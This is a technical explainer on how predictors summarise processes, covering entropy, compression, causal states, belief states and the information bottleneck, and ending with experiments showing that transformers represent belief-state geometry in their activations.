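# How learned models summarise and compress processes, and when those summaries are reliable

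## What is a process, and what is a summary of one?

A process is anything that produces a sequence of states or observations over time, whether by a fixed rule, by chance or by both. Examples include written English, the weather, a game of chess and the clicking of a Geiger counter. Predicting a process means assigning probabilities to what it will produce next, based on what it has produced so far. Because the record of the past keeps growing while a predictor's memory stays fixed, the predictor has to keep a shorter summary of the record, and the quality of its predictions depends on what that summary contains. The theory comes mostly from information theory and the physics of chaotic systems, and the experiments mostly from machine learning.

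Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on when the room cools to 19 °C and off when it reaches 21 °C. A logger records the temperature every five minutes, and the room warms or cools by half a degree between readings. The readings are the observations. Whether the heater is on is a hidden state, because it affects the next reading but isn't recorded in the log. A model of the process is any description (equations, a table, a trained network) from which one can compute probabilities for the next reading.

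After a reading of 20.0 °C, the next will be 20.5 if the heater is on and 19.5 if it is off. We need the reading before that to know which, because a room that has just warmed from 19.5 must have its heater on. The last two readings therefore predict the next as well as a month's log of 8,640 readings would. A summary is a function of the past that a predictor keeps in place of the past. The summary here fits in three bits of memory because it only has to distinguish eight situations: the two turning points, and three temperatures between them, each either rising or falling.

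Predicting a room's temperature is harder if someone occasionally opens a window. The room warms more slowly on some days, and one or two readings are no longer enough to tell why. The best a predictor can do is estimate the probability that the window is open and update it with each reading. This probability distribution over hidden states is called a belief state. A related concept is the causal state, which groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities for every future.

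A predictor has to group possible pasts in some way because their number grows exponentially with their length, as Paul Riechers, a physicist who applies the theory of prediction to neural networks, explains in the interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. With two possible observations per step, a hundred steps allow about 10³⁰ different pasts. The idea that a state can stand in for a history goes back at least to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which describes a source of text as a system that moves between states and produces a letter at each move. Shannon called the states the "residue of influence" of the preceding letters.

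### Entropy, mutual information and entropy rate

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Shannon defined the entropy as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

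Another example is a coin with memory. Its first flip is fair, and each later flip repeats the previous face with probability 0.9. Heads and tails still come up equally often in the long run, so an observer who has seen none of the earlier flips has one bit of uncertainty about the next. Seeing the most recent flip reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between neighbouring flips, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

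The entropy rate is the average uncertainty, in bits per step, about the next observation for someone who knows the whole past. Shannon obtained it as the limit, as N grows, of F_N, the uncertainty about a symbol for an observer who knows the N − 1 symbols before it. F_N never rises as N grows. For the coin with memory, F₁ is 1 bit, and F₂ and all later terms are 0.47 bits, because flips before the last add no information. The last flip is therefore a complete summary of this process, and no predictor, however large, can get below 0.47 bits per flip. For the thermostat without the window, the entropy rate is zero.

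Symbols far apart in a sequence can share information without depending on each other directly. In the coin with memory, flips ten steps apart still share about 0.008 bits because each flip influences the next, but an observer who has seen the last flip learns nothing more about the next one from the older flip. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured small but significant mutual information between English characters thousands of places apart, and they point out that such a correlation does not by itself imply a direct dependence.

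### Why prediction and compression are the same task

If a predictor gives a symbol probability p, writing that symbol down takes log₂(1/p) bits. That is one bit at a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits at 0.9, and 3.3 bits at 0.1. The file is therefore short when the predictor gives high probability to what actually happens. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, comes within a bit or two of this total for a whole message, and the coin with memory shows how it works.

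The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities of the first flip, so that heads has the part from 0 to 0.5 and tails the rest. It keeps the part for the flip that occurred, divides that part in proportion to the probabilities of the second flip, and so on. For the message heads, heads, tails, the interval shrinks to 0–0.5, then to 0–0.45, then to 0.405–0.45. Its final width, 0.045, is the product of the three probabilities, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1. The encoder then writes the shortest string of binary digits whose range lies wholly inside the interval, here 01101, which stands for the numbers from 0.40625 to 0.4375. A decoder with the same model recovers the flips by making the same divisions and finding which part contains that range at each step.

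The three flips take five bits, more than one bit per flip, because the message contains an unlikely switch. Three heads in a row take two bits. Over long messages the rounding stops mattering, and a thousand flips take about 470 bits. A worse model produces a longer file, about 795 bits if it puts the chance of a repeat at 0.6 and 1,000 if it treats the coin as fair. The average number of bits per flip when coding with a model's probabilities is called cross-entropy. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) applies this to language models, noting that their performance as compressors depends almost entirely on the quality of their predictions. An ideal predictor's cross-entropy falls to the entropy rate as the context lengthens, so *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) can use the code length of real language models as a proxy for the uncertainty of text itself.

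A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If appending a certain symbol makes a compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect assigned that symbol a probability of 1/8. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used this method to continue half-finished images with gzip, the common file-compression program, though the results were much noisier than a language model's.

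Delétang and colleagues also ran the comparison in the usual direction, on a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), reduced the text to 8.3% of its size, while gzip reduced it to 32.3%. These figures exclude the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes, and including it makes the compressed file some 140 times as large as the original. The 8.3% is therefore evidence of how well Chinchilla predicts text, but the method is not a practical way to save storage. Bad predictions can make a file larger even when the model's size is excluded. A small network they trained only on Wikipedia text compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its size but more than doubled the size of a set of photographs.

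Researchers have looked for summaries mostly in transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which in English average four or five characters, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Since log(1/p) is the code length again, training a network to predict the next token trains it to compress text. Inside the network, each position has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which at first represents the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions. The vector carried from layer to layer is called the residual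 stream. The network computes the next-token probabilities from the vector's final value alone, so anything from the past that affects the prediction has to be in it by the last layer.

### Cellular automata

Cellular automata make it easy to distinguish a shortage of information from a shortage of computing power, which is hard to do with a coin or a text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. Only the starting pattern can be random.

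In an elementary cellular automaton, the grid is a single row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram numbered them by writing the eight results in order, from pattern 111 down to 000, and reading them as one binary number. Rule 110 is 01101110 in binary. If it starts from a single 1 among 0s, the next three rows contain 11, then 111, then 1101.

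| Rule | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The last column uses the four classes from Wolfram's *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (1984), which groups automata by what they do from a disordered start. Class 1 automata reach the same uniform state from almost any starting state. Under rule 128, for example, a cell stays 1 only if both neighbours are also 1, so every finite block of 1s shrinks from its edges until it disappears. Class 2 automata leave separate structures that stand still or repeat. Under rule 4, isolated 1s last forever and all other 1s vanish at the first step. Class 3 automata, such as rule 30, produce patterns that appear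 random. In class 4 automata, such as rule 110, localised structures move and collide in complicated ways.

The classes differ in how far one can predict them without running them. Under rule 128, one can find a cell's value after t steps by checking whether the 2t + 1 cells centred on it all started as 1. In class 2, a cell's value far in the future depends only on a limited region of the starting row, while in class 3 that region grows without limit. For class 4, Wolfram suspected that no method does substantially better than explicit simulation.

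The scheme is rough, and its details have changed. In 1984 Wolfram put none of the 256 elementary rules in class 4, and he conjectured that class 3 automata might have simple algorithms. Israeli and Goldenfeld report in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that he later came to suspect that most rules in classes 3 and 4 allow no large shortcut. They also call the assignment of rules to classes "somewhat subjective". Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* shows borderline automata, including one that could count as class 1, 2 or 3 depending on the definition.

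### Three ways in which a summary can fail

A summary can let a predictor down in three separate ways, and these organise what follows.

*A summary can omit something that the future depends on.* The latest thermostat reading does this. At 20.0 °C it leaves one bit of uncertainty that the previous reading would have removed, and neither more training nor a faster computer can remove it. The gzip results of Delétang and colleagues show how large the effect of an omission can be. The program compressed Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size when it had the whole file, but only to 48.1% when they cut the file into pieces of 2,048 bytes, so that each piece lost the text before it. An omission can be hard to notice in a short passage. When Shannon generated text by choosing each word on the basis of the previous word alone, one stretch ran "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which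 is passable for ten words but doesn't form a coherent sentence. How much of the past a predictor of English needs is still an open question. Shannon thought that uncertainty about the next character levelled off at around 100 characters of context. With modern language models, Scheibner and colleagues found it still falling at about 10,000 characters of web text, although for poetry it seemed to level off.

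*Training has not found the right summary.* A network may settle on a different summary even when a good one exists and the network has room for it. Scheibner and colleagues measured the code length of a 1.7-billion-parameter model at several stages of training. Code length came close to its final value early on for short contexts, but improved much more slowly for long ones. The network had the same text available at each stage, so the stages differed in how much it had learned to use the distant part.

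*Predicting the future takes more computation than the model can do.* A row of cells under rule 110, together with the rule, determines the row a thousand steps later. A predictor that has both needs no more information, and training has no further regularity to find in the data. The predictor still has to work through the thousand steps unless a shortcut exists, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. Computational irreducibility is the claim that some processes have no substantial shortcut. Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains given the available information, not the computation needed to use that information. The later row therefore has zero entropy given the first row and the rule, even if the predictor can do no better than guess.

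## What is the smallest summary that predicts as well as the whole past?

A causal state groups all pasts that give the same probabilities for every future, so a predictor can remember the state instead of the whole past and predict just as well. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the idea in 1989, and the theory that grew out of it is called computational mechanics.

The golden mean process produces sequences of 0s and 1s, such as 1101011101, under two rules. A 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by a 0 or a 1 with equal chance. All pasts that end in 1 give the same probabilities for the future, and so do all pasts that end in 0. The process therefore has two causal states, "last 1" and "last 0". It spends two thirds of its time in "last 1", because it leaves that state with probability one half at each step and always returns one step later. *Information Accessibility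 and Cryptic Processes* (2009) explains that the process gets its name because the number of sequences it allows grows with each extra symbol by a factor that approaches the golden ratio.

The epsilon-machine of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. The golden mean process has one with three transitions.

| State now | Symbol produced | Probability | Next state |
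|---|---|---|---|
| last 1 | 1 | 1/2 | last 1 |
| last 1 | 0 | 1/2 | last 0 |
| last 0 | 1 | 1 | last 1 |

In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) describe the search for causal states as a series of finer and finer groupings. One first groups pasts by the probabilities they give for the next symbol, then splits the groups by the probabilities for the next two symbols, then three, until no group splits further. For the golden mean process, the first grouping is final. A process that repeats 0, 0, 1 forever needs a second round. The first round separates pasts followed by 0 from pasts followed by 1, and the second splits the pasts followed by 0 into those followed by 00 and those followed by 01.

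Shalizi and Crutchfield use the word "causal" in what they call an "extremely weak sense", meaning that one class of events regularly follows another. *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) uses the term "predictive states" instead, partly to avoid confusion with the stronger, usual meaning of "causal". It also lists many independent reinventions of essentially the same idea, the earliest from 1971.

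### Why causal states are sufficient, minimal and unique

Researchers used causal states for about ten years before Shalizi and Crutchfield published the first full proof that these states are the best possible summary. The proof has three parts.

*Sufficient* means that the causal state predicts as well as the whole past does. By definition, the causal state keeps all the information from the past that helps predict the future. No summary can predict better than the whole past, because a summary is computed from the past and cannot add information to it.

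*Minimal* means that no summary that predicts equally well is smaller, where size is the summary's entropy in bits. If a summary puts pasts from two causal states into one class, its prediction for that class averages two different distributions, which leaves more uncertainty than knowing which one applies. A summary that predicts as well as the whole past must therefore keep the causal states apart, although it may split them further. In the golden mean process, a summary that stores the last two symbols distinguishes 11, 01 and 10, each with probability 1/3. This takes 1.585 bits and predicts no better than the two causal states, which take 0.918 bits. Storing nothing takes zero bits but leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol, compared with 0.667 bits given the causal state.

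*Unique* means that any summary of the same size that predicts equally well is the same set of classes under different names, except possibly for pasts with probability zero. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes any other optimal predictor as "really a disguised version of the causal states".

A predictor can also update its causal state from the current state and the next symbol, without going back to the record. If two pasts share a state and the same symbol follows both, the two longer pasts must also share a state with each other. Otherwise, some future beginning with that symbol would have had different probabilities after the two original pasts, which contradicts the definition of a causal state.

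The minimality result applies to predicting futures of every length, but a smaller summary can be enough to predict just the next symbol. In the process that repeats 0, 0, 1, two classes, "0 next" and "1 next", predict the next symbol perfectly. But a predictor that holds only "0 next" and then sees a 0 cannot tell which class to move to. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi prove that if a summary is sufficient for the next observation, and one can compute its next value from its present value and the new observation, then it is sufficient for the whole future. Their proof extends an earlier result for discrete symbols to continuous measurements. The result is useful for machine learning, where models often train on one-step prediction alone.

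The original proofs assume that observations and time steps are discrete, that the statistics of the process do not change over time, and that the predictor knows the exact probabilities of all sequences. A researcher with a finite data set can only estimate these probabilities, and so may separate pasts that belong together or group pasts that don't. The theory also assumes that the predictor only observes the process. An agent whose actions change the process may need a different summary.

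### Why memory can exceed predictive information

The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states. It measures how much information about the past an optimal predictor stores on average. The golden mean process has two causal states, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so its statistical complexity is 0.918 bits.

Predictive information, also called excess entropy, is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. We can compute it from Shannon's F_N, the uncertainty about a symbol given the N − 1 before it, by adding up the amounts by which each F_N exceeds the entropy rate. In the golden mean process, F₁ is 0.918 bits and all later terms equal the entropy rate of 0.667 bits, so the predictive information is 0.252 bits. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes this quantity as the "cost of amnesia". An observer who forgets everything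 about the process faces a total of 0.252 bits of extra uncertainty before predicting as well as they did originally.

So an optimal predictor has to hold 0.918 bits to have 0.252 bits of information about the future. The difference is the uncertainty about the present causal state that would remain even if the whole future were known. If the next symbol is a 0, the state must be "last 1". If the next symbol is a 1, which happens two thirds of the time, both states are equally likely, and later symbols don't help because the process is in "last 1" after that 1 in either case. One bit of uncertainty two thirds of the time averages 0.667 bits, and subtracting this from 0.918 leaves 0.252. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) gives the same values and calls the gap between statistical complexity and predictive information crypticity.

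The even process has no such gap. It produces 1s only in runs of even length between 0s. Its two causal states record whether the current run has an even or odd number of 1s so far. After an even number, a 0 or a 1 follows with equal chance, and after an odd number a 1 must follow. The process has the same state probabilities and entropy rate as the golden mean process. But one can recover its state from the future by counting the 1s before the next 0, so all 0.918 bits are predictive information.

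| Process | Entropy rate | Statistical complexity | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 repeated | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Golden mean process | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Even process | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Coin that repeats its last face with probability 0.9 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Coin that repeats its last face with probability 0.51 | 0.9997 | 1 | 0.0003 |

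In the last row, recording the previous face takes a full bit, even though knowing it barely changes the odds. If the probability of a repeat were exactly 0.5, the two states would merge and the memory would drop to zero. Perfect prediction can therefore require much more memory for very little gain, which is a reason to look at summaries that predict slightly less well.

### Belief states

The causal states of the golden mean process are easy to track because the last symbol reveals them. Often an observer knows how a process works but not which hidden state it is in, and has to keep a belief state. Write the belief as a row of probabilities η, one for each hidden state. For each symbol x, let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, produces x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the new belief is

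η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator gives the probability of seeing x and ending in each state. The denominator adds these up to get the total probability of seeing x, so that the new beliefs sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule for a moving target.

Take a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are "zero next", "one next" and "random next". An observer who arrives at an unknown moment gives each state probability 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is a 1:

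- "Zero next" could not have produced it.
- "One next" would certainly have produced it and moved to "random next", which contributes 1/3.
- "Random next" would have produced it half the time and moved to "zero next", which contributes 1/6.

The total is 1/2. Dividing by it gives probability 1/3 to "zero next" and 2/3 to "random next".

| Symbols seen | Zero next | One next | Random next |
|---|---|---|---|
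| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Every other sequence makes the observer certain of the state within three symbols. The observer then stays certain, because a state and the symbol it produces determine the next state. There are seven belief states in all, four that the observer passes through on the way to certainty and three that remain possible afterwards. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) treats the temporary states as a measure of the computational effort needed to work out which state a process is in.

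The number of belief states can also be infinite, as Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, notes. This happens even with very small generators. Here is one with three hidden states, A, B and C:

- In A, it produces a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance.
- In B, it either produces a 1 and stays, or produces a 0 and moves to C, with equal chance.
- In C, it produces a 0 and returns to A.

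The output consists of runs of 1s with pairs of 0s between them. After a pair of 0s, the observer knows that the generator is in A. A single 1 then leaves A and B equally likely, because a generator in A produces a 1 whether it stays or moves. After two 1s the probability of B is 2/3, after three it is 3/4, and after n it is n/(n + 1). The probability that a 0 comes next is half the probability of B, so it rises from 1/4 to 1/3 to 3/8 and approaches 1/2. Every run length gives a different prediction, so an optimal predictor has to count the 1s, however many there are.

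These belief states are also the causal states of the process, because no two of them give the same predictions. Long runs are rare, so the average memory is still finite. It is about 2.89 bits, nearly twice the entropy of the generator's three states (1.52 bits), so predicting this process takes more memory than producing it.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. In the generator above, the beliefs lie on one edge and at the corner for C. If several states remain possible after every symbol, the beliefs can spread across the triangle and form a fractal. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) predicts that trained networks represent the shape formed by the beliefs internally, and the next section describes how it tests this.

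### How much of the past is worth keeping

If a predictor cannot store its causal state exactly, it has to decide what to lose. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, start by asking how much of what an observer records has any bearing on the future. Let S(T) be the entropy of a record of length T. The predictive information between a past of length T and a future of length T′ is

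I = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

For long records, S(T) grows in proportion to T. This proportional part cancels in the formula, and the remainder grows more slowly than the record. In the golden mean process, a record of N symbols has an entropy of 0.252 + 0.667N bits, and the formula always gives 0.252 bits. A record of 1,000 symbols contains about 667 bits, of which less than 0.04% is information about the future.

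Predictive information can grow as the record gets longer. Bialek and colleagues showed this with three simulated chains of a billion spins each. A spin is a magnet that points up or down, so a chain of them can be written as a sequence of 1s and 0s. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength. In the second, the strength took a new random value every 400,000 spins. In the third, distant spins also influenced each other, with random strengths that changed at the same interval. The entropy of all three chains grew almost linearly with length. After subtracting the linear part, the remainder was constant for the first chain, grew logarithmically for the second and grew as a power law for the third.

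The difference comes from how much there is to learn. Only the last spin matters if the observer knows the fixed strength, but each further spin improves the estimate if the strength is unknown. Similarly, an observer predicting a coin of unknown bias has to keep the numbers of heads and tails. When a process has K unknown parameters, predictive information grows as (K/2) log₂ N with the record length N, so each doubling of the record adds about half a bit per parameter. It grows faster still if a longer record keeps revealing new kinds of regularity. Bialek and Tishby suggest in *Predictive Information* that written text is like this, because tens of letters teach a reader how letters form words, and hundreds also teach how words form phrases. They cite older statistical studies in which the predictive information of text grew roughly as the square root of its length. Scheibner and colleagues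 found that uncertainty was still falling at 10,000 characters of web text, which also suggests that no small, fixed summary of text is complete.

### The information bottleneck

The past–future information bottleneck turns the choice of what to lose into an optimisation problem. It looks for a summary R, which may include some randomness, that minimises

I(past; R) − β I(R; future)

The first term is the number of bits the summary holds about the past, and the second is the number it holds about the future. β sets how many bits of memory one is willing to use for each bit of prediction.

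Suppose a predictor of the golden mean process sees only a noisy copy of the causal state, wrong 10% of the time. Its information about the past falls by about half, from 0.918 to 0.48 bits, and so does its predictive information, from 0.252 to 0.125 bits. Its uncertainty about the next symbol rises from 0.667 to 0.793 bits.

A summary can hold the same 0.48 bits about the past but predict better if its errors are distributed differently. One that always records "last 1" correctly, but mistakes "last 0" for "last 1" about 31% of the time, keeps 0.158 bits about the future. It predicts better because a recorded "last 0" is always right, so the next symbol is certain to be a 1. By the bottleneck formula, this is the best summary of its size, with β at about 3.5.

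For this process, the best summary stores nothing about the past when β is below about 2.7, because no gain in prediction then justifies the memory it requires. As β grows, the mistakes become rarer, and in the limit the summary is the causal state. The bottleneck method gives the best trade-off between memory and prediction for each β, but someone still has to choose β, and the calculation requires the true probabilities.

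### How one-step errors add up

A model with a slightly imperfect summary makes slightly wrong one-step predictions. In a rollout, where the model's own predictions become its next inputs, these errors accumulate. A simple bound on this accumulation uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.01, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most one percentage point.

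Suppose that the model's one-step predictions are on average within ε of the true ones, over pasts that the real process produces. The distribution of its T-step rollouts is then within Tε of the true distribution of T-step futures. The proof replaces the real process with the model one step at a time:

1. Generate a future of T steps entirely with the true probabilities.
2. Generate it again, but let the model take the last step. The distribution changes by at most ε, because the two versions differ only in that step.
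3. Let the model take the last two steps, then the last three, and so on. Each version differs from the one before it in a single step, which both take from a genuine past. The model then continues both in the same way, and this cannot move them further apart.
4. After T replacements the model takes every step. The total change is at most T times ε.

If ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.1 after ten steps. After a hundred steps it is 1, the largest possible distance, so it no longer limits the error. The actual error can be close to the bound or far below it. A model that produces an impossible symbol 1% of the time has an ε of 0.01, and its chance of producing at least one is 9.6% within ten steps and 63% within a hundred. A model that gives a fair coin a 51% chance of heads also has an ε of 0.01, but the distance after a hundred flips is only about 0.08.

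The bound assumes that ε holds at every step of the rollout. A one-step test on short contexts does not establish this if the model's summary gets worse as the context grows. The test must also use the same process that the model will predict, because the error on unfamiliar pasts could be any size.

Training usually measures code length instead of total variation, but Pinsker's inequality relates the two. If a model uses δ bits per symbol more than an ideal predictor, its average ε is at most √(0.35δ), so an excess of 0.001 bits allows an ε of about 0.019. Excess bits add up over a rollout, and applying the inequality to all T steps at once gives a bound of √(0.35Tδ). This bound grows more slowly than Tε. For the same excess, it is about 0.19 after a hundred steps.

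Total variation is a poor measure for forecasts that give a single value for a continuous quantity. If the true temperature is exactly 20 °C, forecasts of 20.01 °C and 30 °C are both at distance 1 from it. The bound gives no useful limit in such cases, so forecasters of systems such as the weather track the size of the error in degrees instead.

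## What summaries do trained networks form?

For a process with known hidden states, researchers can calculate the belief state that an ideal predictor would hold after any sequence of symbols. To check what information a network keeps, they train it on a process they built, record its internal vectors (activations) and compare these with the calculated belief states. This line of work began in 2024 with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

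### The Mess3 process

The first experiment used Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states, each paired with one of three symbols, A, B and C. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produces a symbol at each move. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The state it arrives in then produces its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

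An observer who knows these numbers can apply the belief update from the previous section.

| Symbols seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, then A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, then B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, then A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Seeing a letter maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it, with a different map for each letter. Applying these maps repeatedly produces ever smaller copies of the same pattern, so the beliefs form a fractal.

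The network was a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. For every possible input sequence, the experimenters recorded the vector a after the last layer and calculated the correct belief b. They then used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that make Wa + c as close to b as possible. Researchers call this a linear probe. Geometrically, the experimenters were looking for a flat, two-dimensional view of the 64-dimensional activations that puts each sequence as close as possible to its correct belief. The view they found closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

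A regression that combines 64 numbers might produce an impressive shape by accident, so the experimenters ran several controls. In one, they assigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences, which leaves the fractal unchanged. The regression then put every sequence at the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activations carry no information about the belief. They also fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, where the error was about the same. They repeated the analysis at several points during training and found that the fractal emerged gradually, with the fit improving as the network's predictions improved.

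These controls don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the network stores only the probabilities of the next symbol. In Mess3, each belief gives a different set of next-symbol probabilities, and a linear formula converts beliefs into these probabilities and back, so such a network would pass the same test.

### Distinctions that matter only later

The Random-Random-XOR process, or RRXOR, separates the two explanations. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who knows when a group of three begins has to remember the first bit to predict the third, even though the first bit doesn't help predict the second. RRXOR has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities.

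A network that stored only next-symbol probabilities would not need to distinguish belief states that give the same probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* tested this by measuring the distances between a network's representations of pairs of belief states. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in the measured distances (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-symbol probabilities explained only 31%. The network had therefore kept information about later symbols, although it was trained to predict only the next one.

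The RRXOR geometry appeared only when the experimenters joined the vectors from all the layers into one. The last layer only has to supply the next-symbol probabilities, so it can lose distinctions that matter for later predictions. Later positions can still recover these distinctions, because attention gives each layer access to what the same layer received at earlier positions.

To predict well, a network must contain the relevant information, but it need not represent it linearly. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that it predicts RRXOR perfectly, and its activations do not represent the beliefs linearly. The linear format is therefore an experimental finding about networks trained by gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. The 2024 experiments did not establish how a network computes its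 beliefs.

### How attention approximates the belief update

The exact update works through a sequence one symbol at a time, with each step starting from the result of the last, whereas attention gathers information from all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers reconcile these two ways of processing a sequence. They trained single-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream just after attention and again after the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that processes each position separately.

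After the MLP, the activations matched the belief fractal. After attention alone, they formed a different fractal, which Piotrowski and colleagues could predict from a simplified update:

constrained belief = starting belief + Σ (belief given one symbol alone − starting belief)

The sum runs over all the symbols so far. Each symbol contributes the change it would make to the belief about the present state if it were the only symbol seen.

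Older symbols contribute less. Let x be the probability of moving to each of the other two states. These moves are equivalent to choosing one of the three states at random with probability 3x and otherwise staying put. The chance that no random choice has happened in n steps is (1 − 3x)ⁿ, so a symbol's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the attention weights shrank at about this rate. With x = 0.15, each symbol counted about 0.55 times as much as the one after it.

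The simplified update is wrong in a predictable direction. Suppose x is 0.15, each state produces its own letter 60% of the time, and the observer sees a run of As. The table gives the probability of state A under each update.

| Number of As | Exact update | Sum of separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| very many | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum overshoots because it counts each A as new evidence, even though the earlier As already made another A likely. The MLP then transforms the result into nearly the correct shape.

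The theory also explains why some versions of Mess3 need two attention heads. A head is one unit of attention, with its own weights over earlier positions. If x is above 1/3, the process is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay where it is. Seeing an A then counts against state A one step later and in its favour two steps later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce this alternation, and networks with one head predicted worse. In networks with two heads, the heads pushed the belief in opposite directions, and their combined effect alternated as the theory requires.

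This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it predicts the attention weights and the intermediate activations as well as the final ones. But it covers a narrow case. The predicted intermediate shape fits best when a state produces its own letter between 20% and 60% of the time. Piotrowski and colleagues also have no formula for the MLP's correction.

### Processes with no finite classical model

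A generalised hidden Markov model uses the same update formula as an ordinary one, but its entries need not be probabilities and can be negative, as long as every sequence of symbols still gets a valid probability. Some processes that need infinitely many states in an ordinary hidden Markov model need only three numbers in this form.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on two such processes in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. Repeated measurements of a single quantum bit can generate the first, the Bloch Walk process, whose belief states lie in a disc instead of a triangle. The second, the Moon process, lacks even a finite quantum generator but has a three-dimensional generalised one. "Quantum" here describes the mathematics of the compact model. The networks ran on ordinary computers, and their activations are lists of real numbers,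 which can represent points in a disc as easily as points in a triangle.

The compact descriptions matched the activations closely, with R² between 0.99 and 1.00 for angles between pairs of belief vectors. Riechers and colleagues also tested classical approximations that predict from the last three symbols, which gave R² of 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. The compact descriptions fitted networks with random weights poorly. Transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, which carry a single state forward from step to step, all developed the same geometry. These results rule out a summary that holds only the beliefs of the three-symbol approximation, but not every larger classical model.

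### Factored representations

A process with many parts could have far more joint hidden states than a network has dimensions. Suppose two copies of Mess3 run side by side, and the network sees each pair of letters as a single token. Each copy has three hidden states, so there are nine combinations. A belief about them has nine probabilities, but only eight are independent because they sum to 1. If what the observer knows about one copy has no bearing on the other, each joint probability is the product of two separate ones. If the first copy is in state A with probability 0.85 and the second is in state B with probability 0.6, both are true with probability 0.51. The belief can then be described with four numbers instead of eight, two for each copy.

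| Three-state parts | Dimensions of a joint belief | Dimensions of separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 6 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |

A joint belief about N parts needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each part need 2N in total. A network that keeps the separate beliefs has a factored representation.

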